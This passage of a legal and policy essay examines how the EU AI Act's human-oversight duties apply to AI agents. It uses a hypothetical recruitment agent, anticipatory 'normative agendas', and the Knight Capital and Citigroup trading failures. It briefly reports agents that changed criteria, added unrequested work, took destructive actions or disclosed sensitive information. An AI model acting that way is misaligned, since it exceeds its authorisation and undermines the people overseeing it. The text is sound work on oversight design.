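Even then, officials will not examine most such agents before they go on sale. Nannini and colleagues explain that providers of nearly all Annex III systems assess their own compliance, and that only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Authorities can later order a provider to withdraw a system, and can fine it. A ban on agents that people cannot oversee would therefore depend on honest providers and capable regulators, which makes it similar to what Gardhouse and colleagues are asking for.

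### Infeasible measures and unnecessary ones

A provider might try to escape the bar by relying on the words "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4). It could show that the agent works too fast for anyone to override its decisions, then argue that the Act does not require an override control because one that cannot work is not "appropriate".

The wording of Article 14 counts against this view. In the European Commission's consolidated text, "when technically feasible" appears only in Article 14(3)(a), which covers built-in measures, and not in Article 14(3)(b), which covers measures for the deployer. If the provider cannot build a control into the software, it must look for one that people can apply from outside it. Article 14(4) does not mention feasibility, and Article 14(1) requires effective oversight without any such exception.

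Nannini and colleagues tie the qualifier to the remaining risk, so the provider cannot avoid the duties in this way. On their reading, the recruitment agent may open files without anyone being able to intervene each time, because little depends on it. But the speed at which the agent sends rejections does not by itself justify leaving people unable to override them.

This reading is more convincing. If infeasibility were an excuse, a provider could weaken its duties by making its agent faster and harder to follow, and the most autonomous systems would have the least oversight. A provider can still comply under this reading, since it can slow the agent down, hold back its rejections, give it fewer powers or not sell it for recruitment. The clause on technical infeasibility in the draft European standard can help providers choose another form of oversight, but a standard cannot remove a requirement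 of the Act.

### Whether a ban follows

If an agent does not meet Article 14, its provider cannot legally put it on the market as a high-risk system. But an agent may still meet Article 14 when one kind of oversight fails. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that agents must have effective oversight, and argues that providers can meet this requirement partly through oversight that people set up before the agent acts. If that works for a particular agent, the case for excluding it fails.

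Nannini and colleagues are inconsistent about which agents the requirements exclude. At one point they treat their proposed action-by-action oversight and records as the only way to comply. By their own account, no existing infrastructure provides this, so every high-risk agent would seem to be excluded, whether or not it drifts. Elsewhere they say that providers need not have solved the engineering problems before sale, as long as they identify the risks, document how they reduce them, and detect when those measures stop working, to the degree the Act requires. The milder position fits Article 14 better, because Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not prescribe the technical means.

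Whether agents can meet the duties then depends on what "effective" means. Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law, addresses this in a May 2026 commentary on Article 14. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), Fink organises the Act's requirements around the overseer's authority, working environment and understanding of the system.

These markers give different results for the recruitment agent depending on how it is set up. A recruiter may have full authority to withdraw a rejection and understand the scores well, but if the agent sends each rejection within seconds, the working environment still prevents effective oversight. If the agent holds the rejections until late morning and picks out 100 files for the recruiter to read, the oversight may well be effective. Both set-ups use the same model, so it makes little sense to ask whether "agents" as a class are lawful.

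Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, asked what must be overseen, when, and by whom under the Commission's original proposal. The final Act is fairly clear about who must oversee, because it requires deployers to assign competent people. It leaves the timing much more open, requiring only that oversight be possible while the system is in use. The recruitment agent's compliance is most likely to depend on when oversight must happen.

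It will also be hard to prove that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts this requirement with matters such as documentation, which an assessor can check against a list. An employer could instead plant 40 plainly wrong rejections among a night's 2,000 and count how many the recruiter withdraws in time. Catching 38 would look effective, unlike catching three, but the Act sets no pass mark, so a provider whose recruiters catch 25 cannot tell from the text whether it may sell the agent.

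### Blame for failures nobody could prevent

Nannini and colleagues report Fink's worry that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", a person who is held responsible for failures they could not realistically have prevented. In the podcast that Leiden University summarises, Fink makes this point about civil servants who are formally accountable for decisions but lack the time or understanding to influence them. Fink calls this setting the human up for failure, and warns organisations not to relax other safeguards just because a person is overseeing the system.

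*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the same problem, after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. Its example is a reviewer who sees 300 of an agent's proposals a day and approves harmful ones. It argues that the organisation remains accountable under data protection law, and that the approvals are evidence of badly designed oversight. But no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person who reviews its actions.

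Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, see more value in the link between oversight and blame, because it makes a natural person accountable for what the system does. That is reasonable if the person could have acted differently. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) includes this condition in its definition of effective overseers, who must meet the conditions for moral responsibility and have intentions that suit the role. By that standard, a recruiter who had no chance to stop a rejection was not an effective overseer, and the fault lies with whoever designed or organised the oversight.

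The Act is consistent with this, since Articles 14 and 26 place duties on providers and deployers and none on the overseer personally. An employer could still discipline the recruiter. The risk of misplaced blame is another reason not to let providers drop a control because it is infeasible. If they could, the employer would still have to appoint an overseer under Article 26, and the recruiter would hold that title without any power to override the agent.

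## The view that oversight must be set before the agent acts

A recruiter who cannot follow an agent's 12,000 actions in a night can still decide beforehand what the agent may do and when it must stop and ask. Kevin Baum, Maximilian Kiener, Markus Langer and Johann Laux develop this idea in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They want rules set in advance to supplement live supervision and determine when a person steps in.

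The argument for this view starts from a dilemma. If a person checks each action, the agent loses the autonomy that made it worth using, but if a person looks only at overall patterns, the harm may be done before the pattern shows. In the example given, an agent handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full diary. Over a week, though, the refusals fall disproportionately on students asking for supervision, because those requests tend to arrive at short notice. The leader would have rejected that pattern but could not have seen it in any single refusal.

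The second half of the dilemma is weaker when outputs can be delayed. If the recruitment agent holds its rejections until late morning, the recruiter can look for patterns before anyone receives one. But some harms are too small to detect from one night's decisions. Suppose 240 of the 2,000 applicants have had a career break, and the agent rejects them five percentage points more often than the rest. On one night, that gap could easily be chance. It would be hard to dismiss after ten nights, but most of the rejections would have gone out by then.

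### Supervisory control and meaningful human control

The proposal draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which describes how people supervise machines such as autopilots and industrial robots. The supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the work, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue that more automation makes monitoring harder, so supervisors are more useful before and after the run. Managers delegate in a similar way, but they can ask an employee whether the reason for an instruction is clear. Nobody can rely on such a conversation with an agent, so the reasons behind the instructions have to be written out.

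There is some evidence of this shift among programmers. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) reports observations of 19 experienced developers using programming agents and an analysis of 102 Reddit discussion threads. Developers put effort into detailed plans so that they would have less to supervise later. Yet agents sometimes changed the criteria or added work nobody had asked for, and one participant said that gaps in a plan became visible only at review. In the 30 threads the researchers coded first, 366 passages concerned reviewing finished work, 204 concerned planning and 73 concerned live monitoring. These figures count what people wrote about, not the hours they worked, and the researchers had chosen threads that discussed supervision at length. The findings suggest that developers still need to review the work after planning it. Programmers also have an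 advantage over recruiters, since they can usually discard bad code before anyone uses it.

The other source is the theory of meaningful human control, which came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Some writers in that debate thought careful planning of an attack was enough, while others insisted on a human decision close in time to each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions instead:

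- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. An image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background fails this condition, even if its answers are right.
- Tracing: it must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it, who understands it and can bear responsibility. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash in this way, through the earlier decision to drink.

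Neither condition requires anyone to be watching when the agent acts. Later work on tracking separates immediate reasons from more distant ones, such as plans and values. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, recounts a thought experiment in which Lucy takes manual control of her self-driving car, and the car takes it back when she fails to slow down for an obstruction. Her wish to drive is an immediate reason, and safety is a more distant one that outranks it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues think live review handles immediate reasons reasonably well, but someone has to set the distant ones before the agent starts.

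### The normative agenda

On this view, a document called the "normative agenda" sets the terms of oversight before the agent acts. It states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand control back to a person. The conditions for handing back control, called escalation triggers, can include high uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes or a drift in the overall results.

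Oversight then runs in three phases. In the specification phase, a person writes the agenda and perhaps tests it on simulated cases. In the action phase, the agent works within the agenda, and a trigger can call a person in. In the inspection phase, the person checks what the agent did against the agenda and revises it for the next run. Being able to revise the agenda matters because, as Baum and Laux argue, a choice that nobody can revisit while the system is in service is ordinary design rather than oversight. In their example, a car brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene, but a person who can adjust the brakes' sensitivity still has some control over them.

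The agent may not follow the agenda just because it is written down, so Baum, Kiener and colleagues rely on three kinds of mechanism: training that disposes the agent to respond to the agenda, limits inside its decision process, and limits outside it, such as restricted permissions and tripwires. They also require the system as a whole to be able to represent reasons that have exceptions, to keep records that a person can realistically read (a million machine-readable justifications would not qualify), and to put revisions into effect promptly.

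### An agenda for the recruitment agent

An employer could write a short agenda for the recruitment agent along these lines, with invented numbers:

- Purposes: rank applicants against the published requirements for each vacancy. Accuracy takes priority over finishing by morning.
- Authorisation boundaries: the agent may open files, score them, update the database and draft emails. It may not search for applicants online, change the requirements or send a rejection before 11 a.m.
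- Considerations: relevant experience counts for more than job titles. A missing certificate counts against an applicant unless the CV shows equivalent training.
- Escalation triggers: hold any application that scores within two points of the cut-off. Pause the run if the agent rejects more than 85% of any 200 consecutive applications. After every 500 applications, compare people who have had a career break with everyone else, and pause if their rejection rate is more than 15 percentage points higher. Skip this comparison until at least 100 people with a career break have come up.

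Suppose the run starts at 10 p.m. By midnight the agent has scored 500 applications, but only 60 come from people with a career break, so the software skips the comparison. By 2 a.m. the agent has scored 1,000 applications. It has marked for rejection 108 of the 120 applicants with a career break (90%) and 616 of the other 880 (70%). The gap is 20 percentage points, so software outside the agent pauses the run and phones the recruiter on duty.

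The recruiter opens ten of the 108 files and finds that the agent has been counting years of unbroken employment, although the vacancies require only years of experience. They add a line to the agenda saying that experience need not be continuous, and the agent rescores the 120 files in about 29 minutes. If the gap closes and the run resumes at 3 a.m., the agent finishes at 7 a.m., four hours before any rejection can go out. At the next inspection, the employer might lower the minimum from 100 people to 50, which would have caught the problem at midnight, though a smaller sample also produces more false alarms.

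The escalation worked partly because somebody had anticipated that the agent might mark candidates down for career breaks. If it had marked down foreign degrees instead, the run would have continued, and the recruiter would have had to notice the pattern in the morning. The escalation also worked because someone with the authority to change the agenda answered the phone at two o'clock.

### Whether an agenda satisfies Article 14

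Baum, Kiener and colleagues match their three requirements to the abilities in Article 14(4). Readable records correspond to understanding and monitoring the system (point (a)), and an agenda that expresses reasons helps the overseer interpret outputs (point (c)). The ability to revise the agenda, together with tripwires and hand-overs, supports the override duty (point (d)) and the stop duty (point (e)). They argue this shows that their scheme is compatible with the Act, which is a weaker claim than saying that an agenda alone is enough.

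The mapping must first be consistent with Article 14(1), which requires that people can oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use". Baum and Laux accept that in the anticipatory mode nobody monitors the deployer's system while it runs, but they place this mode of oversight within the longer period from the system's first deployment to its retirement. On that view, an employer that inspects the agent and revises its agenda every morning is overseeing it while it is in use, even though the agent is idle then. This is a fair reading of "period", since people say a lift is in use even when nobody is riding in it.

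A revision made the next day doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't help people whose applications were processed the night before. The Act does allow for rules fixed in advance. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, refers to built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override. But the recital also calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". A rule fixed beforehand is therefore best understood as a measure that makes oversight possible. If nobody inspects the results and no trigger ever alerts a person, the rule is a safety feature operating without human oversight.

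Point (d) is harder for the scheme to satisfy. An employer can decide in advance not to use the agent for a certain vacancy, which covers part of the duty. But nobody can disregard, override or reverse an output that does not exist yet. A rule against penalising career breaks may prevent a bad rejection, and a revised rule may prevent the next one, but neither lets the recruiter override a rejection the agent has already produced. Baum and Laux's own test, whether a person can intervene before the decision takes effect, supports this objection. In the example, the hold on rejections and the recruiter on duty made the override possible. The agenda arranged for both, but it would not have satisfied point (d) without them.

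Point (e) likewise requires that the overseer be able to intervene or interrupt. A tripwire can stop the agent sooner than a person would, but the recruiter also needs a stop button for problems that no trigger covers. Meaningful human control would not satisfy this requirement by itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may respond to the reasons of its designers or of legislators instead of its operator's, but Article 14(4) gives the abilities to the person the deployer has assigned.

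The mapping has no counterpart to point (b), awareness of automation bias. This gap matters because an agenda may create its own bias. A recruiter who knows that the software will phone if anything goes wrong may take a night without a call as proof that nothing went wrong.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues assume that the deployer writes the agenda and the provider supplies a system that can follow it. They leave open whether writing the agenda could count as a substantial modification, which would make the deployer a provider with all of a provider's duties. A provider could reduce that risk by stating in its original assessment which settings a deployer may change.

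### Objections and failures

One objection is that an agenda creates an illusion of control. An employer could keep a well-written agenda and a signed inspection record for every morning even though nobody opens a file. Baum, Kiener and colleagues concede that their scheme cannot prevent this, but argue that it makes the pretence easier to detect, because an outsider can check whether the agenda contains real reasons and whether anyone has compared the agent's conduct with it. This is a reasonable reply, but it depends on someone outside the employer checking.

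Another objection is about moral luck. If two employers write equally careful agendas but only one happens to receive applicants its agenda did not foresee, it would seem unfair to blame only that employer. The reply is that having to answer for a harm is different from deserving blame for it. Under what Kiener calls "strict moral answerability", the person in charge owes those affected an explanation even if they did nothing wrong, because they had the chance to take precautions. Luck can still affect whether that explanation amounts to a justification, an excuse or an admission of fault.

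That account fits one person supervising their own agent, as in the correspondence example. Baum, Kiener and colleagues say that it needs further work before it can cover cases where several people share oversight or where an institution is in charge. The deployer of a high-risk system is usually an institution. In the recruitment example, a head of department might approve the agenda and a recruiter inspect the results. If the recruiter cannot change the agenda, they should not be held responsible for what it left out.

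When something does go wrong, the scheme distinguishes four kinds of failure and assigns each to whoever could have prevented it.

| Failure | What it would look like in recruitment | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda does not mention career breaks, although the employer should have thought of them | The employer |
| Translation | The agenda covers career breaks, but the software cannot turn the instruction into something the agent can use | The provider |
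| Compliance | The agent has a usable instruction and does not follow it | The provider |
| Inspection | The results show the pattern, but nobody reads them properly | The employer, or the provider if the records are unreadable |

More careful drafting would not prevent every failure of specification. Kozlovski points out that people often lack sufficient reason to conclude either that one option is better than another or that the two are equally good, as when choosing between careers in law and music. The same can happen when comparing an applicant who has long experience with one who has a rare qualification. An agenda could require such cases to go to the recruiter, but a single score hides them, because scores of 71 and 70 make one applicant appear better than the other.

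Whether an agent will keep to its agenda is a separate problem. Baum, Kiener and colleagues cite a test of live agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including destructive actions and the disclosure of sensitive information. They conclude that current agents do not appear to meet their three requirements in any demanding sense, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until agents do. Their position is close to that of Nannini and colleagues, who would keep agents with untraceable drift off the market, but Baum, Kiener and colleagues leave open whether an agent that fails their requirements also breaches Article 14.

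This view's first requirement rules out an agenda that reduces reasons to a closed list of rules, even if the agent then handles every case correctly. Article 14 contains no such condition. A recruitment agent that applies fixed thresholds and holds rejections, with a recruiter on duty, could therefore fall short of this view's standard and still give the overseer the abilities that the Act requires.

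## Machine speed and the stop rules for algorithmic trading

Since January 2018, EU law has required firms that trade by algorithm to have both fixed limits and people on duty. These rules are a good test of one objection to the stop duty, that a fast system will do its damage before anyone can react.

In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) states that AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside the AI Act's high-risk uses, although the list is reviewed annually. Some trading algorithms follow fixed rules and may not be AI systems. Article 14 of the Act therefore does not apply to trading algorithms, and a firm that follows the EU's algorithmic trading rules has not shown that it could meet Article 14. But those rules address the same practical problem as Article 14's stop duty, that of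 how a person can halt a fast system soon enough to make a difference.

### From testing to the kill functionality

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's directive on markets in financial instruments, sets the basic duty. According to a note by the law firm A&O Shearman, *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance on algorithmic pre-trade controls*, trading systems need resilience, enough capacity, suitable thresholds and limits, and safeguards against incorrect orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) turns these requirements into specific controls. A firm cannot avoid the controls by having a trader approve each order before it is sent, because ESMA still counts trading as algorithmic if a computer sets the order's timing, price or quantity.

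Before using an algorithm, the firm must test that it does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that staff can switch it off in a stressed market. It must run these tests away from live systems. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds and the number of venues it uses. Every year, the firm must check that its systems and emergency controls can withstand twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

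Software then checks each order before it goes to a trading venue, such as a stock exchange. Price collars block or cancel orders outside a set price range. Other limits cap the value and size of an order and the number of messages the firm can send. Firms must have hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader but let them continue.

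Automatic throttles count how many times a trading strategy has run and, after a set number, switch the trading system off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The AI Act's stop duty requires that a person be able to stop the system, whereas a throttle stops it automatically and leaves a person to decide whether to restart it. If that person responds slowly, trading resumes later, but the system sends no orders in the meantime.

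While the firm is sending orders, the trader in charge and an independent risk control function must both monitor the algorithm in real time. The software must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm must take remedial action "as soon as possible", so its staff have no fixed deadline. The firm must also test its out-of-hours contact procedures, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. Article 26 of the AI Act, by contrast, lets the deployer set overseers' working hours.

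If these controls are not enough, Article 12 of the regulation requires a "kill functionality". The firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it is connected to. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and, where applicable, clients who trade through the firm. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*, which reproduces the EU text, lists no known changes to the article since 3 January 2018.

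So that the firm can cancel orders selectively, Article 12 requires it to be able to identify the algorithm responsible for each order, and the trader, desk or client behind it. Without that information, a firm with one faulty algorithm might have to cancel all its orders, including those meant to reduce its risk.

The kill functionality cancels orders, but it does not undo executed trades or switch off the algorithm, which could send more orders. The regulation separately requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to have other ways of managing the remaining orders and positions.

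ESMA (2017) said that the kill functionality rule does not, in practical terms, oblige firms to integrate their systems so that one button cancels every order. The AI Act leaves similar room by allowing a "stop" button "or a similar procedure".

Trading venues have their own controls in case a firm cannot stop itself. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, as adopted, requires venues to have a kill functionality for three situations:

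- a member asks for help because it is technically unable to delete its own orders;
- the order book contains erroneous duplicate orders;
- the market operator or a regulator has ordered a suspension.

The same article separately lets venues cancel or revoke completed transactions if their volatility controls or trading system malfunction. That wording covers faults at the venue but not a trader's typing error.

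Venues also use circuit breakers, which halt trading or restrict order prices when the market moves too sharply. Under guidelines from ESMA (2017), a venue should immediately announce when a halt starts, what type it is and when it ends. Markets Media's *ESMA delivers rules on single volume cap, SIs, circuit breakers* reported in April 2025 that ESMA had sent the Commission draft rules to streamline how venues set circuit breakers and what they disclose.

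### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, more than five years before the EU rules applied, one of its systems ran out of control for about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

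A few days earlier, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server still had an old program that could no longer detect when a customer's order was complete, so it would keep sending orders to the market indefinitely.

- From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent automatic emails that mentioned an error. Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
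- When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. Their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit or raise automatic alerts, and it gave inaccurate reports when volumes were high.
- Technology staff looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old program on those servers as well.
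- After about 45 minutes, Knight stopped sending the orders. From 212 customer orders, the system had made more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million, and SEC (2013) reports that it paid a further $12 million to settle the charges.

On average, this was almost 1,500 trades a second. Someone who pressed a stop button five seconds after the first faulty order would have let through more than 7,000 trades. But if the losses had built up evenly, those five seconds would have cost less than $1 million, and almost all of the damage would have come in the rest of the 45 minutes.

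An automatic limit could have blocked the orders much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion. Had they grown at an even rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies.

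The SEC also found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They could see that something was wrong but tried to repair the system while it was still trading. Knight needed to disconnect the system itself. A power to cancel unexecuted orders would not have been enough, because the losses came from trades that had already gone through and the servers kept sending new orders.

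### Citigroup, May 2022

Citigroup's London trading arm, which was subject to UK rules derived from the EU's, had many more automatic controls when one of its traders made a mistake on 2 May 2022. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gives a detailed timeline in its *Final Notice* (2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) covers the same trade and the firm's earlier problems in its own *Final Notice* (2024).

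The trader wanted to sell shares worth $58 million. They typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value, which created orders worth $444 billion in 349 stocks. A failed data feed hid the mistake, because the one field the trader checked used a default price of minus one and so showed −58,000,000, the number they expected to see.

| Time | Automatic controls | People |
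|---|---|---|
| 08:48 | | The desk that monitors internal trades hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 08:54 | | The trader enters the order |
| 08:56 | Hard blocks stop 58 orders worth $248 billion. A pop-up lists 711 warnings, with 18 visible at a time | The trader overrides the soft warnings without scrolling through them, then confirms the remaining $196 billion |
| 08:56:40 | The trading system rejects seven orders worth $7 billion and begins to process the other $189 billion. It raises 284 alerts within six seconds | The covering desk does not escalate the alerts |
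| 08:56:40 to 09:10:30 | Four controls suspend 242 orders worth $163 billion | The covering desk calls other desks and checks newswires to find out why the market is falling |
| 09:07 | | The trader checks a risk system, sees a large and growing short position and goes back to the order |
| 09:10:30 | | After several attempts, the trader cancels what is left |
| 09:31 | | A second monitoring team emails the covering desk. It gets no reply and follows up four hours later |

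The automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the mistaken total. By the time the trader cancelled, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, or about 0.3% of that total. The trading algorithm also limited the sales by splitting the orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, but it normally traded this way and the splitting was not a safety control. Even so, the sale coincided with a fall of just over 4% in a broad European share index within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it almost £62 million in total.

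The human stop still mattered because it cancelled $24.6 billion of orders that the algorithm could otherwise have kept selling for the rest of the day. But the trader noticed nothing for more than ten minutes after selling began, and cancelled the orders only after 13 minutes and 50 seconds. Neither monitoring team warned the trader. In their notices, the FCA and the PRA describe the second team's problem differently. The FCA says the team's monitoring system filtered out all but eight of the information alerts, while the PRA says it filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts.

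Most of the failures involved controls that the firm had set badly or left out. One missing control was a hard block on the total value of a set of orders, which would have stopped everything. The New York desk had had one since 2013. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by 15%. The firm had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, because of volatility early in the pandemic, and had not reviewed it since.

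After the incident, Citigroup lowered the threshold back to 5% and set a $4 billion hard block on total value for the London desk. That block would stop a repeat of this trade, but it would let through an order fifty times the $58 million the trader intended. A hard block has to leave room for unusually large legitimate trades, so catching smaller mistakes still depends on someone reading a warning. The pop-up was poorly suited to that because it put 711 warnings in one list.

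### How well firms maintain their controls

ESMA's briefing draws on a review it carried out with national regulators in 2024 to follow up on the 2022 "flash crash in the Nordics". Most firms had built limits into their trading and risk management, but ESMA found their practices "often divergent and not always robust".

Parts of ESMA's guidance address the kinds of failure seen at Citigroup and Knight. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block require some active input, such as re-entering the order details. It also recommends that firms apply their limits both to the original order and to the smaller orders an algorithm splits it into, and keep a running total in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop. Knight's system had no adequate control of this kind.

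ESMA also expects firms to be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent. An employer that runs a recruitment agent on the provider's servers would need the same power, since it may discover a problem when it cannot reach the provider.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate limits that applied to orders before they left the firm, and many enforced these limits on an internal server that blocked any order in breach. The problems were mainly with testing and with the people responsible for the controls. Some firms' simulations did not appear to cover a wide range of market conditions. Some firms had not clearly defined who owned the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand well how they worked. At some firms, a few employees had to investigate a large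 volume of alerts about possible market abuse.

The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) adds that the regulator used attestations with two firms to make sure they improved. The sample was small, and the FCA relied mainly on firms' own assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings. Its published findings do not mention kill functionality. The review is therefore better evidence that firms have automatic limits than that their staff could stop an algorithm quickly.

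### Whether people are too slow

People react too slowly to review 1,500 trades a second or to press a stop button before the first bad trade. But under the AI Act, oversight should prevent *or minimise* risks, so a stop that comes after some harm can still serve its purpose.

If harm grows at rate *r* and a person takes time *t* to stop it, the total harm is about *r* × *t*. An automatic limit caps the total at *L*, so the harm is whichever is smaller, *r* × *t* or *L*. Knight lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes with no effective limit. A limit that halted trading at $20 million in losses would have taken effect after about two minutes. Staff could then have spent the other 43 minutes looking for the fault without the system adding to the firm's positions.

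At both firms, people spent most of the time noticing the problem or working out what to do. A firm can shorten that time with better alerts, clear authority to stop and someone watching. People cannot react in milliseconds, so the firm also needs automatic limits that apply until someone responds. Both cases come from enforcement action. Regulators have little reason to publish orders about algorithms that someone switched off in time, so enforcement cases make slow stops look more common than they are.

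This division of work, in which machines contain losses until a person decides whether to stop, is a good model for the stop duty. The limits can't replace the person, because they catch only what someone has already quantified. Citigroup's limits left $24.6 billion free to trade until the trader intervened.

The trading rules are a less useful model for the override duty. Nobody can realistically override an order that executes within milliseconds, and the kill functionality does not require that anyone be able to, because it covers only unexecuted orders. Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act has no such limit, so a provider of a high-risk agent cannot rely on the trading rules to argue that the agent's decisions may take effect before anyone can override them.

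The recruitment agent takes one action every 2.4 seconds, so a recruiter who needed a minute to press stop would let through 25 more actions, or about four applications. The bigger problem is that nobody may notice a fault in time. If the recruiter is asleep and no alert goes out, the agent can process all 2,000 applications before anyone knows something is wrong.

### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

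Trading orders have a standard format that includes what to buy or sell, how much and on what terms, so a firm can block a dangerous order without knowing why the algorithm produced it. An AI agent's actions have no common format, and their number or size may reveal little about the harm they cause. An employer can limit its agent to 50 rejection emails an hour, but that limit applies equally to fair and unfair rejections.

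Orders also pass through a small number of gateways, where one set of controls can check them all. The recruitment agent works through an email system, an applicant database and a calendar, each with its own permissions. An agent with a web browser can reach many more services, which makes it harder to say where a halt must take effect. An exchange also has its own kill functionality, but no such intermediary operates between the agent and the applicants.

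A trading firm can cancel an order while it is waiting at a venue. Most of an agent's actions take effect immediately, though, and an employer cannot cancel an email in the same way once it has reached the candidate. To cancel emails that are still waiting to be sent, the employer needs to know which ones the agent wrote. If the agent uses the recruiter's own account, the employer may be unable to cancel the agent's emails without also cancelling the recruiter's.

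Blocking an action can cause harm if another action depends on it. The PRA describes an incident at Citigroup in May 2018, when a client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff split the purchase in two and got one part through, but did not see the rejected sale until the auction had closed. The unmatched purchase pushed up the share price, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Agents' actions often depend on one another in this way. For example, if a limit blocks a rejection email after the agent has marked the candidate as rejected, the database will be wrong.

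Trading firms also have a stronger incentive to set strict limits, because they lose their own money when an algorithm fails. Other investors can suffer too, as some did when Knight's orders moved share prices. But an employer whose agent wrongly rejects 300 applicants may lose nothing it can measure, so it has less reason to pay for someone to watch the agent overnight.

An employer can recreate some of the conditions that make the trading rules work. If the rejections held until 11 a.m. all wait in one outbox, they resemble unexecuted orders, because software can count them and the recruiter can cancel any or all of them. If each message is also labelled with the vacancy and the agent version that produced it, the recruiter can cancel one faulty batch without affecting the rest.

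The employer could add a throttle that pauses the agent after every 200 rejections until the recruiter restarts it. If the agent rejected 1,400 of the 2,000 applicants, it would pause seven times. A trading firm has staff on duty whenever it is sending orders. The employer would also need someone on duty at night, or would have to accept that the agent will not finish by morning. The outbox would also cover only the rejections. Interview invitations that the agent sends directly from the calendar would bypass the outbox unless the provider routed them through it too.

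## Whether "reverse the output" covers completed actions

Unlike a trading order still waiting at an exchange, a rejection email cannot be cancelled once the candidate has read it. Whether the provider can still meet the override duty then depends on what "reverse the output" means in Article 14(4)(d). If the output is only the decision to reject, the recruiter can reverse it by changing the candidate's status. If it includes everything the decision caused, no provider could comply, because nobody can undo the fact that the candidate read the email.

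### What counts as the output

The Act's examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, which "can influence physical or virtual environments". This wording separates an output from its influence, but with an agent that line is hard to draw. When the recruitment agent rejects someone, its language model writes an instruction to the email software, the software sends a message, and the candidate reads it and perhaps accepts a job elsewhere.

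The model's instruction is unlikely to be the output, because it never leaves the system. The override duty applies to AI systems, and Nannini and colleagues stress that an agent is a system, not a model. The email does leave the system, and it fits two of the Act's examples of output because it is content and also communicates a decision. The candidate's choice to take another job is part of the email's influence.

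Database entries and payments are less clear. A record marked "rejected" is content the agent produced, so it is probably an output even though it also changes the employer's database. A payment is not among the examples of outputs, but the list is not exhaustive, and a payment carries out a decision.

### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, the overseer must be able to reverse the decision, while liability and other law deal with its effects. Lawyers often use "reverse" this way, as when an appeal court reverses a judgment even though the losing party has already sold a house to pay it. Points (b) and (c) of Article 14(4) also use "output" for something that people rely on and interpret, which describes a score better than a bank transfer. AESIA's guide heads point (d) "Autonomy to decide", which emphasises the overseer's freedom to choose rather than the repair of damage. Finally,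 a provider that designs software cannot control what a candidate does after reading an email.

Other laws leave gaps. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points to the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It gives claimants access to evidence and allows courts to presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, including when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But it compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, not for a lost chance of a job. A rejected applicant might have a claim under equal-treatment law if, for example, a penalty for career breaks mainly harmed women, but they would first have to find out why the agent rejected them.

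### The broad reading

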